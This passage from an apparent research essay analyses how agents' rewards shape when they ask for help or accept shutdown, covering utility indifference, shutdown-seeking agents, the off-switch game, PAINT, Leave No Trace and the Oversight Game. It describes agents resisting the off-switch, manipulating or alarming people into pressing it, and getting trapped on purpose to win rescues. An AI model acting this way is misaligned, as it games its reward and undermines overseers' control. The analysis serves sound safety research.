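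Another problem can make the agent provoke its own shutdown. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Nobody else presses the button, so it now stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore expects 10 from the toss, although the coin is just as likely to land tails as before. If the agent can't reach the button, it may instead commit itself to destructive behaviour after bad luck, so that somebody presses the button.

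Armstrong's original version avoids part of this problem by having the explosives triggered by an event whose probability the agent can't change, such as a quantum measurement. A person's decision to step in, however, depends on what the agent does.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later gets reward for serving drinks to people who wear one. It gets the most reward by giving everybody a wristband, averaging 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to visitors who look old enough. Among other remedies, they suggest basing the reward on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked for identification, which the robot can't change by handing out more wristbands. The same method could apply to rescues. If the penalty depended on whether a fixed default policy would have got stuck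 in the same situation, an agent couldn't lower it by getting trapped on purpose.

### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) considers the extreme case of rewarding shutdown, in which shutdown is the agent's final goal. If such an agent gets access to its off-switch, it presses it. The paper describes this as a tripwire, since an agent that learns how to escape human control would shut itself down instead of doing harm.

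The obvious objection to shutdown-seeking agents comes from Soares and colleagues' work on shutdown payoffs that are too high. If the agent can't reach the off-switch, it has an incentive to make people press it, and people press off-switches when a machine does something alarming. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious.

An agent that values shutdown has a stronger incentive to alarm people into shutting it down when the other routes to shutdown are harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shutdown is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and people will shut the agent down once it finishes a task that takes 20 steps. Doing the task is worth 0.9²⁰ × 10, or 1.2. If alarming behaviour gets somebody to press the button within 3 steps 80% of the time, it is worth at least 0.8 × 0.9³ × 10, or 5.8. The agent therefore does better by alarming people than by doing the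 task. Putting an off-switch within the agent's reach removes this incentive, but the agent then presses it at once and does no work.

Designers can also create a shutdown-seeking agent by accident, as with the walking robot that loses reward for its distance from the goal. If a learner loses 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, carrying on forever is worth −10 and being stopped is worth 0, so the learner has an incentive to seek shutdown.

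### How shutdown differs from rescue

The models fit some kinds of help much better than others.

| In learning | In the off-switch game | In the shutdown-button model |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for help | Fee for asking (zero in the original game) | A low payoff for shutting down acts as a charge, a high one as a reward |
| Rescue | None; the person can only allow an action or stop it | None; a press ends normal work |
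| Trap | The harmful action that the person would stop | Closest to being switched off |
| Payoff | The person's utility | The agent's own goal, plus a correction |

The penalty for asking for help works almost the same way in the off-switch game as it does for a stuck agent. A stuck agent asks when γV(r) − c, the discounted value of the state after a rescue minus the penalty, is greater than V(s), the value of its current state. A robot in the off-switch game asks when E[max(U, 0)] minus the penalty is greater than the best it can do alone. But a rescue puts the agent in a better state, while the person's answer in the game gives the robot information. The game is therefore a good model of a language-model agent that doesn't know what counts as a "quick" pit stop, or of a purchasing agent that doesn't know the delivery deadline. It is a poor model of a robot at the bottom of a trench, which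 may know exactly what is wrong and still be unable to climb out.

For an agent with positive rewards, shutdown is like falling into a trap. In the four-state example, switching off the agent in the ordinary state lowers its value from 10 to 0, while rescuing it from the barren trap and returning it to the ordinary state raises its value from 0 to 9. With the same reward, the agent therefore gains both by asking for rescue and by avoiding the off-switch, so an agent that readily calls for help when it is stuck may not accept being stopped. If its rewards are negative, the agent may instead gain from shutdown in almost any state.

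The other large difference is whose payoff the agent maximises. The robot in the off-switch game maximises the person's utility, so a veto from the person can only prevent something the robot would also want to prevent. A learning agent maximises the reward its designers wrote down. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of 4 for every box it throws out, whether or not the papers matter. Throwing out a box without asking is now worth 4 to the robot, while asking is worth 2.8, because the person says no 30% of the time. The robot does better by not asking, even though it has learned nothing false about the person and the person would be better off if it asked (2.8 instead of 1.0).

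If the reward does match the person's utility, a learner can discover the value of deferring without any theory of what the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot never gains by waiting if it treats the person as a random event that presses the switch with a fixed probability, whatever the action is worth. If acting is worth 1.0 and the chance of a press is 50%, waiting is worth only 0.5. But this applies to a robot that calculates with the wrong model. A learner that has asked about many boxes has received a reward of 4 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, so it correctly estimates that asking is worth 2.8. It will ask, provided it has also thrown out enough boxes without asking to learn that the average there is only 1.0. Throwing out those boxes may mean losing papers that matter.

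Laboratory experiments have also tested whether language models obstruct their own shutdown, but testing a finished model isn't enough to show which training reward, if any, produced the behaviour.

### Why an indifferent agent doesn't ask for help

Utility indifference keeps an agent from provoking a press of the shutdown button to raise its total reward. When applied to rescues, it also removes the agent's reason to ask for help when it is trapped.

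In the four-state example, a rescue leads to the better region, so a request is worth 18 before any penalty. To make the agent indifferent between requesting and not requesting, a designer has to subtract the value a rescue adds in each state, which is 18 − V(s).

| State | Value without help | Subtract | Value of a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Lost, ten steps away | 3.5 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
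| Barren trap | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Trap that still pays | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In every row, asking is worth exactly as much as not asking, so the agent in the barren trap has no reason to avoid a rescue or to call for one. If calling takes any effort or carries any further penalty, the agent stays where it is. Otherwise, whether it asks depends on how its software breaks ties. The subtraction is largest in the barren trap, where the person most wants to hear from the agent.

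The balance in the shutdown model works because a good agent should leave the button alone in every situation. Asking for help is different because the person wants the agent to ask in traps and not elsewhere. The agent therefore has to gain from asking in a trap and lose from asking in other states, and adjustments that make it exactly indifferent everywhere can't produce this difference. For the same reason, an agent that learns as if interruptions never happened doesn't learn that they could free it. Safe interruptibility protects the person's ability to step in, but the person still has to notice that the agent is stuck.

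There is one unwelcome exception. An agent with Soares and colleagues' correction might arrange a call for help before it gets into trouble, for the same reason that it would build an arm to press the button after tails. Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 8, or a shortcut that is worth 10 half the time and otherwise ends in a trap worth 0. The shortcut's expected value is 5, so the robot would take the safe route. But suppose it first sets up an alarm that brings a person whenever it falls into the trap, and the designers apply the correction to interventions of this kind. The robot now gets through in exactly the cases where nobody intervenes, so it values the shortcut at 10 and takes it. It calls for help when it is trapped, but it falls in half the time on a route that it would otherwise have avoided.

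## How can training make an agent ask when stuck and not otherwise?

An agent that is indifferent to rescue has no reason to ask for it. An agent that receives the same penalty for every intervention asks correctly only if it values every trap less than every state in which it should continue. Designers can address these problems in three ways. They can have a separate detector, rather than the reward, decide when to ask, give the agent and the person the same reward, or penalize only some interventions. In each case, somebody has to supply information that the agent can't get by itself, such as which states are traps or how much a question bothers the person.

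### A detector that makes the request

In PAINT, a system built by Xie and colleagues, requests for help depend on a small neural network that is separate from the robot's policy. This classifier estimates the probability that the robot can still get back to its starting states, and the program requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. Because the policy doesn't choose when to ask, there is no penalty for asking that could be set too high or too low.

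Whenever a person resets the agent, they also answer questions about which states it has visited since the last reset were traps, and the classifier learns from the answers. A trial can last tens of thousands of steps, so asking about every state would take too long. But an agent that enters a trap stays there until the reset, so the record between resets is a run of good states followed by a run of trapped ones, and the program only needs to find the boundary. It asks about the middle state first. If the agent could still have got back from there, the boundary comes later, so the program asks about the middle of the second half, and so on. A record of 1,000 steps takes about 10 answers, and one of 25,000 steps about 15.

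Before calling for help, the agent moves at random, for 300 to 500 steps in most tasks, which gives the classifier more examples of trapped states. When the researchers left out the random moves in a maze task, PAINT learned less efficiently.

The labels also change what the agent learns about its own actions. If action a leads to a state that isn't a trap, PAINT makes an ordinary backup. If it leads to a trap, Q(s, a) moves toward

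(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ),

where R_min is the lowest reward in the task and ε is a small number. This is the return of an agent that receives slightly less than the lowest reward at every step for ever. For recent states that nobody has labelled yet, PAINT mixes the two targets according to the classifier's estimate.

The fixed value keeps a rescue from raising the value of the action that led to it. In the earlier example, an arm learned to push its mug off the table because a person always put it back two steps from the coaster. Pushing the mug was worth 0.73 and carrying it was worth 0.39. With PAINT's backup and ε = 0, pushing is worth 0 whatever the person does afterwards, so the arm carries the mug.

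The fixed value also works for traps where the agent still earns reward. In one of PAINT's test tasks, a simulated cheetah has to run at a set speed and is trapped when it flips onto its back. Under the paper's reward formula, a cheetah that lies still on its back still earns reward. An agent that compared values might well stay there, but PAINT ignores any reward earned in a trap.

Xie and colleagues prove that with this backup, under any policy, an action that avoids traps has a higher value than one that leads into a trap, provided that outcomes are deterministic and ε is positive. (The appendix gives ε as −0.1 for two tasks, which is probably a sign error.) The guarantee is much weaker when outcomes are uncertain. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is only that a perfectly safe action has a higher value than actions that end in a trap more than 99% of the time.

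Their second theorem bounds how much value the agent can lose because of classifier errors. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0, the loss is at most 20,000 times the classifier's largest error in any state. No policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if the classifier's error is below 0.005 in every state.

### What PAINT needed to learn

The researchers tested PAINT on four simulated tasks, with five training runs on each.

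| Task | Trap | Resets | Answers from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Trenches | Every 500 steps, by timer | 3,260 |
| Moving a mug | Mug dropped outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Peg dropped off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running cheetah | Cheetah on its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

In the two tasks with objects, PAINT needed about one reset every 25,000 steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods, and the number of resets levelled off as training went on. One of those earlier methods learns to recognise irreversible changes without labels by predicting which of two states came first. Another, MEDAL, has no rule for requesting help. It used only 10 resets but made no real progress. In the cheetah task, PAINT needed about as many resets as an agent that received a correct label at each of 3 million steps.

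The agents also received other help, which makes these numbers look better. In the mug task, they began with 100 demonstrations and 1,000 examples of trapped states. The person also answered between 12 and 17 questions per reset, which may take longer than putting a mug back. In the maze, Xie and colleagues reduced this work by having the program ask only about states where the classifier was unsure. PAINT then reached similar success with fewer than 100 answers.

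The agent's success depends heavily on the labels. When the researchers treated unlabelled states as safe instead of using the classifier's estimates, success in the mug task fell from almost 100% to around 60%. In the maze, they deliberately made labels wrong with a probability of 20%, then took a majority vote over ten neighbouring states to reduce the damage. The agent then succeeded 60% of the time when the errors made trenches look safe, and 80% when they made safe places near the trenches look like traps.

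The classifier can also be wrong when every label is correct. By the end of training in the maze, it classified almost everything off the path to the goal as a trap, including places the agent could have returned from. Xie and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the agent wastes less time exploring. But it also means the agent calls a person when it could find its own way back.

The opposite error, classifying a trap as safe, is worse. If the agent first meets traps late in training, the classifier may make this mistake, and the next request can come very late. The person supplies labels only at a reset, so nothing corrects the classifier while the agent doesn't ask. This resembles the agent that underestimates the value of a rescue and never asks. Between resets, the policy's values also depend on the classifier's estimates, so a trap that is classified as safe and still gives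 reward will attract the agent. In the mug and peg tasks, a timer exposed such mistakes by forcing a reset every 200,000 or 100,000 steps, but the cheetah task had no timer.

Xie and colleagues also tried the simpler rule of asking when the agent's estimated value is low. In the mug task, this rule halved the number of resets, but the agent never performed as well as with the classifier.

### Asking after failed attempts to get back

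Leave No Trace doesn't need labels for traps. After each attempt, a second learned policy tries to return everything to the starting state. If this reset policy fails N times in a row, the program calls a person.

The reset policy can also block an action before it happens. If its reward is 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, its value for an action is roughly the probability that it can undo that action. The designer sets a minimum value, and actions below it are blocked. In a small grid environment, Eysenbach and colleagues raised this minimum from 0 to 0.4, which cut manual resets by 78% and hardly lengthened training.

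The program makes no update for a manual reset, so neither policy gains anything from the person's arrival. A trap that still gives task reward isn't a problem either, because the reset policy is rewarded only for getting back to the start. A lost agent gets N chances to return by itself.

However, an untrained reset policy fails even where a better one would succeed, so the program can't distinguish a trap from a lack of skill. A low N leads to unnecessary calls, and a high N makes a trapped agent repeat useless attempts. When a simulated arm had to push a puck to a target, allowing one attempt required 64% fewer manual resets than resetting after every episode. Allowing four attempts cut the number by a further factor of 2.5, but reduced the reward by up to a quarter. For a cheetah running near a cliff, more attempts brought manual resets almost to zero without reducing its reward. These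 figures are medians over whichever of the five runs solved the task, so they leave out any failures. In PAINT's mug and peg tasks, Leave No Trace needed far more resets than PAINT.

The designer has to define the starting states, and the robot has to recognise them. In simulation, the exact position of every object is known, but a real robot has to infer it from noisy sensors. The method also assumes that the robot can undo the task after completing it. In one grid environment with two equally good goals, the reset policy kept the agent away from the goal it couldn't leave. Such a policy would likewise stop an egg-cracking robot from cracking eggs.

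### Rescues that cause no update

In PAINT and Leave No Trace, no learning update links the last step before a rescue to the first step after it. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) studied such resets in isolation in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*. At every training step, their program had a small fixed probability of returning the agent to the start. The agent kept everything it had learned, and the program made no update for the move.

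One of their environments, a grid 300 cells wide, contains both kinds of return. A cliff runs along the bottom edge, and wind sometimes blows the agent toward it. An agent that falls loses 100 and goes back to the start. Q-learning treats this as an ordinary step, so the value of a fall is −100 + γV(start), where V(start) is the value of the start. A random reset adds nothing to any value.

The penalty for falling is so large here that no agent would fall on purpose, but without it some would. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and the learned route from the start takes 28 steps. Because a fall returns the agent to the start, a fall without a penalty would be worth about 7.5, ignoring wind. An agent at the cliff's edge with 40 steps still to go is in a position worth only 6.8, so it would jump. If the program made no update for the return to the start, the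 agent would never learn that a fall has this value.

Random resets sped up learning in this environment, and the agent still learned the same route. In open grids, they slowed learning when the grid was 60 cells wide but sped it up when the grid was 120 cells wide, where the value of the goal spread back to the start in fewer completed attempts. When an agent with a neural network had to swing a weak car out of a valley, resets helped only if the valley was unusually deep and the only reward came at the goal. Zhou and colleagues ran each grid experiment 2,048 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the grid results.

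Leaving out the update also keeps the agent from learning when a rescue is useful, so the decision to rescue it has to come from a classifier, a count of failed attempts or an attentive person.

### One reward for the agent and the person

Another approach lets the agent decide when to ask, but changes the reward so that the agent gains from asking only when the person also gains. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds this decision to an already trained agent, whose original policy stays fixed. At each step, that policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses whether to play (carry out the action) or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee.

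| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action | Proposed action |
| Agent asks | Proposed action | Person replaces the action, allows it or shuts the agent down |

The person can't override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent systems that act too fast or too often for anyone to stop them by force. If the person always oversees and can only allow the action or shut the agent down, the result is the off-switch game.

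Their guarantee applies to a type of game called a Markov potential game. In such a game there is a single function Φ of both players' policies, the potential. When one player changes policy and the other doesn't, the value of the player who changed rises or falls by exactly as much as Φ. It follows that

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's policy

person's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy.

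Overman and Bayati add the ask-burden assumption, which requires that the person's separate term not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in some state. In other words, being asked brings the person no benefit beyond what Φ already counts.

To see why Theorem 1 holds, suppose the agent gains 2 by playing instead of asking in some state. Its separate term doesn't change, so Φ must have risen by 2. The person's value changes by that 2 plus the change in the person's own separate term, which is at least 0. So whenever the agent gains by asking less, the person doesn't lose.

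The theorem rules out an agent that gains by not asking while the person loses, but it doesn't rule out one that asks too much. If the agent gains 2 by switching from playing to asking, Φ rises by 2, but the person's separate term can fall by any amount, for example by 5 if the person finds questions tiresome. The guarantee covers both asking too little and asking too much only when the two players have identical rewards, so that both separate terms are 0.

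A designer also has to make the assumptions true. The cleaning robot that earned 4 for every box it threw out gained by not asking, while the person lost, so the two can't satisfy both assumptions. Overman and Bayati show that separate rewards can work when oversight always means shutdown, but one of their conditions is that the person values the agent's proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. The cleaning robot fails this condition because it values throwing out a box at 4, while the person values it at 1.0 on average.

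### The shared reward and its guarantees

The simplest way to satisfy the assumptions is to give both players the same reward. At each step, both lose a large amount λ if the agent carries out an unsafe action, a small amount if the agent asks, and another small amount if the person oversees. This shared reward excludes the agent's original task reward.

Theorem 2 shows that, among the pairs of policies that never lead to an unsafe action, the pair with the lowest total cost of asking and overseeing is stable, meaning that neither player can lower the cost by changing alone and staying safe. This follows almost immediately, because both players have the same goal and no safe pair has a lower cost. The theorem assumes that a safe pair exists, and it doesn't show that learning will find the one with the lowest cost.

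Learning could also end with a much worse pair of policies, in which the agent always plays and the person always trusts. If the agent starts asking, the person still trusts, so the agent takes the same action and both receive the penalty for asking. If the person starts overseeing, the agent still plays, so overseeing only adds a penalty. Neither player gains by changing alone, so this pair is also stable, however dangerous the actions are. Overman and Bayati cite a proof that players who learn separately in a potential game will reach a stable pair, but it doesn't establish which one.

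Whether the players leave this pair of strategies depends on where they start. If an unsafe action has an expected harm of 32 and asking carries a penalty of 3, asking is worthwhile when the person oversees more than about 9% of the time, ignoring later effects. A person who has stopped paying attention can therefore teach the agent to stop asking, as in the case where an operator answers only some requests.

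A further theorem shows that if λ is large enough, the best pair overall is safe. The required size is

λ > (charge for asking + charge for overseeing) / ((1 − γ) η),

where η is the lowest probability with which any unsafe pair of policies causes a violation. In the researchers' grid experiment, both charges were 0.1, the discount factor was 0.99 and λ was 50. The condition then holds only if every unsafe pair causes a violation more than 40% of the time. Policies that choose partly at random can be unsafe much less often than that.

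### How the shared reward worked in practice

In the grid experiment, the base policy learned an efficient route to a goal, and the researchers then put lava on it in three places. When the agent asked and the person oversaw, the program picked a safe action at random, so the person could recognise danger but didn't know the route. The share of violations fell from about 15% to 0 by halfway through training. Both players intervened in about half of all steps at first and in 28.2% at the end, which is still a lot of supervision for three hazards.

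The researchers also tried charging the agent 0.05 each time it asked and the person 0.5 each time they oversaw. There were again no violations at the end, but the agent asked in about 40% of steps and the person oversaw in about 32%, so in at least 8% of steps the agent asked and nobody looked. Overman and Bayati's weaker theorem for unequal rewards limits the person's loss to 4κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the largest private part of either reward. Here that limit is 200, four times the penalty for stepping in lava, so it gives no real protection.

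The larger experiment used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a set of scenarios in which a language-model assistant uses tools such as email and payments. In one, a user asks the assistant to unlock the door for everyone invited to tonight's party, and the assistant must decide who counts as invited and how long their access should last. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a chain of 7 to 10 steps, about two or three of them risky, and estimated the probability of harm at each risky step. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3. In the party example, asking only at the two risky steps scores about 21, compared with −32 for never asking and about −18 for always asking.

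Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters then learned to play, one as the agent and one as the person. After training on 114 tasks, they scored 8.4 on average on the other 30, up from about −20. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model in the person's role oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. These figures are averages over ten runs, which the appendix describes as the successful ones, so other runs may have failed.

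The models mainly learned when not to ask. Unnecessary questions fell from between 40% and 50% of safe steps to below 10%. Before training, the models already asked at about 85% of risky steps. Their instructions told them to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky, and the descriptions of risky steps mentioned the problem, for example that the user had given no end time.

The experiment was also unlikely to teach the agent to seek intervention. Each decision was trained only on the reward at that same step, so a later rescue couldn't reinforce the decisions that led to it. And because the base policy was fixed, the agent had little ability to create trouble in order to get help.

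Most importantly, no person took part. A model played the overseer and was trained on the same reward as the agent, so it learned to pursue exactly what the designer had specified. Real operators get tired, have other work and may find questions more annoying than a penalty of 3 for asking implies. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work. The guarantees also depend on the designer's list of unsafe actions. If an unsafe action is missing from the list, the shared reward gives neither player a reason to stop it.

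Like the off-switch game, the Oversight Game is a poor model of rescue, because the person can replace the agent's next action but can't move the agent out of a trap.

### Charging for some interventions

A designer who keeps requests and interventions in the reward can choose which of them to penalize. HACO penalizes the agent only for the first step of a takeover. If the penalty is larger than what the agent gains from the takeover, provoking one no longer benefits it. But the penalty is the same for a long takeover as for a brief correction, although the long takeover may be worth far more to the agent. The person has to step in at the right moment for the agent to get the correct signal.

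Designers can discourage random questions by rewarding relevant ones and penalizing irrelevant ones, as Trinh and colleagues did. But in ordinary work, an agent can often find an answer by searching, and this scheme would reward it for asking instead. Someone also has to know in advance what information each task is missing. This is possible in a test where researchers removed the information themselves, but much harder in real use.

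A third option is to penalize the agent for entering a trap and let it ask for help there without penalty. In the four-state example, a rescue is worth 18 to an agent in a trap. If the person answers requests only from traps, and asking carries no penalty, the agents in both traps ask, since staying is worth 0 in the barren trap and 9 in the rewarding one. An ordinary agent one step from a trap could fall in on purpose, which is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 before any penalty, compared with 10 for staying where it is. A penalty of more than 6.2 for entering removes this incentive. The lost agent's state is worth only 3.5, so deterring it takes a penalty of more than 12.7. With a penalty of 13, all four agents do what the person wants.

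This works where a single charge for requests failed, because the charge affects whether the agent falls in but not whether it asks afterwards.

For this to work, the agent must be charged for a fall whether or not it asks for help. Suppose the charge of 13 applies only when the agent asks, because nobody notices the fall until then. Asking is then worth 5 in both traps. The agent in the barren trap still asks, but the one in the paying trap does not, because its state is worth 9. The designer therefore needs a sensor that detects falls, or regular inspections.

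A penalty for every fall can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose a job near a trap is worth 8, the best alternative is worth 6, and one attempt in five ends in the trap through bad luck. A penalty of 13 per fall lowers the value of the job to 5.4, so the agent gives it up, although the person might have preferred an occasional rescue. PAINT has the same weakness, because it assigns a fixed low value to every fall, however easy the rescue. Penalizing only the falls that a careful reference policy would have avoided in the same situation would solve this. But somebody would have to judge what that policy would have done, which is easy in a simulator and difficult on a real robot.

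None of the studies here tests a penalty for avoidable falls. Eysenbach and colleagues come closest by suggesting a separate penalty for each type of manual reset, but they didn't try it. They acknowledge that their system treats all manual resets as equally bad, although a robot breaking a wine glass is worse than one pushing a block out of reach.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Wrong incentive it removes | Problem it leaves | Who has to get what right |
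|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | Falling in to be rescued; silence because of a charge | Silence in traps that the classifier misses | The person who labels states |
| Leave No Trace | The same two | Calls caused by a weak reset policy; time lost in failed attempts | The designer, who defines the starting states and N |
| Shared reward | Asking too little or too much at the person's expense | Both sides may settle on never asking and never overseeing | The designer, who lists unsafe actions and sets the costs |
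| Charge for the first step of a takeover | Provoking takeovers | Long takeovers cost no more than short ones | The person, who has to step in on time |
| Charge for irrelevant questions | Asking at random | Questions the agent could have answered itself | Whoever lists what is missing |
| Charge for avoidable falls | Falling in on purpose | Silence, if falls come to light only through requests | Whoever detects falls and judges whether they were avoidable |

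Taking the request out of the reward moves the decision about what help is worth into the detector's threshold. Let F be the harm of an unnecessary reset, M the harm of leaving the agent in a trap, and p the probability that the agent is trapped. Asking is better when pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M). PAINT's threshold of 0.5 is right if the two mistakes are equally bad. If leaving the agent in a trap is nine times as bad as an unnecessary reset, the agent should ask when p exceeds 10%, which corresponds to a PAINT threshold of 0.9. Xie and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that 0.5 combined high success with few resets, while higher values such as 0.9 could perform worse. They compared success and resets but did not weigh time spent in a trap separately.

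The system can also learn more easily from an unnecessary request than from a missed trap. After an unnecessary request, a person labels the states and corrects the classifier, but after a missed trap, nobody comes to do so. A simple remedy is a timer that forces a reset from time to time, whatever the agent does. At ten steps per second, PAINT's timer of 100,000 steps in the peg task would limit an undetected trap to less than three hours.
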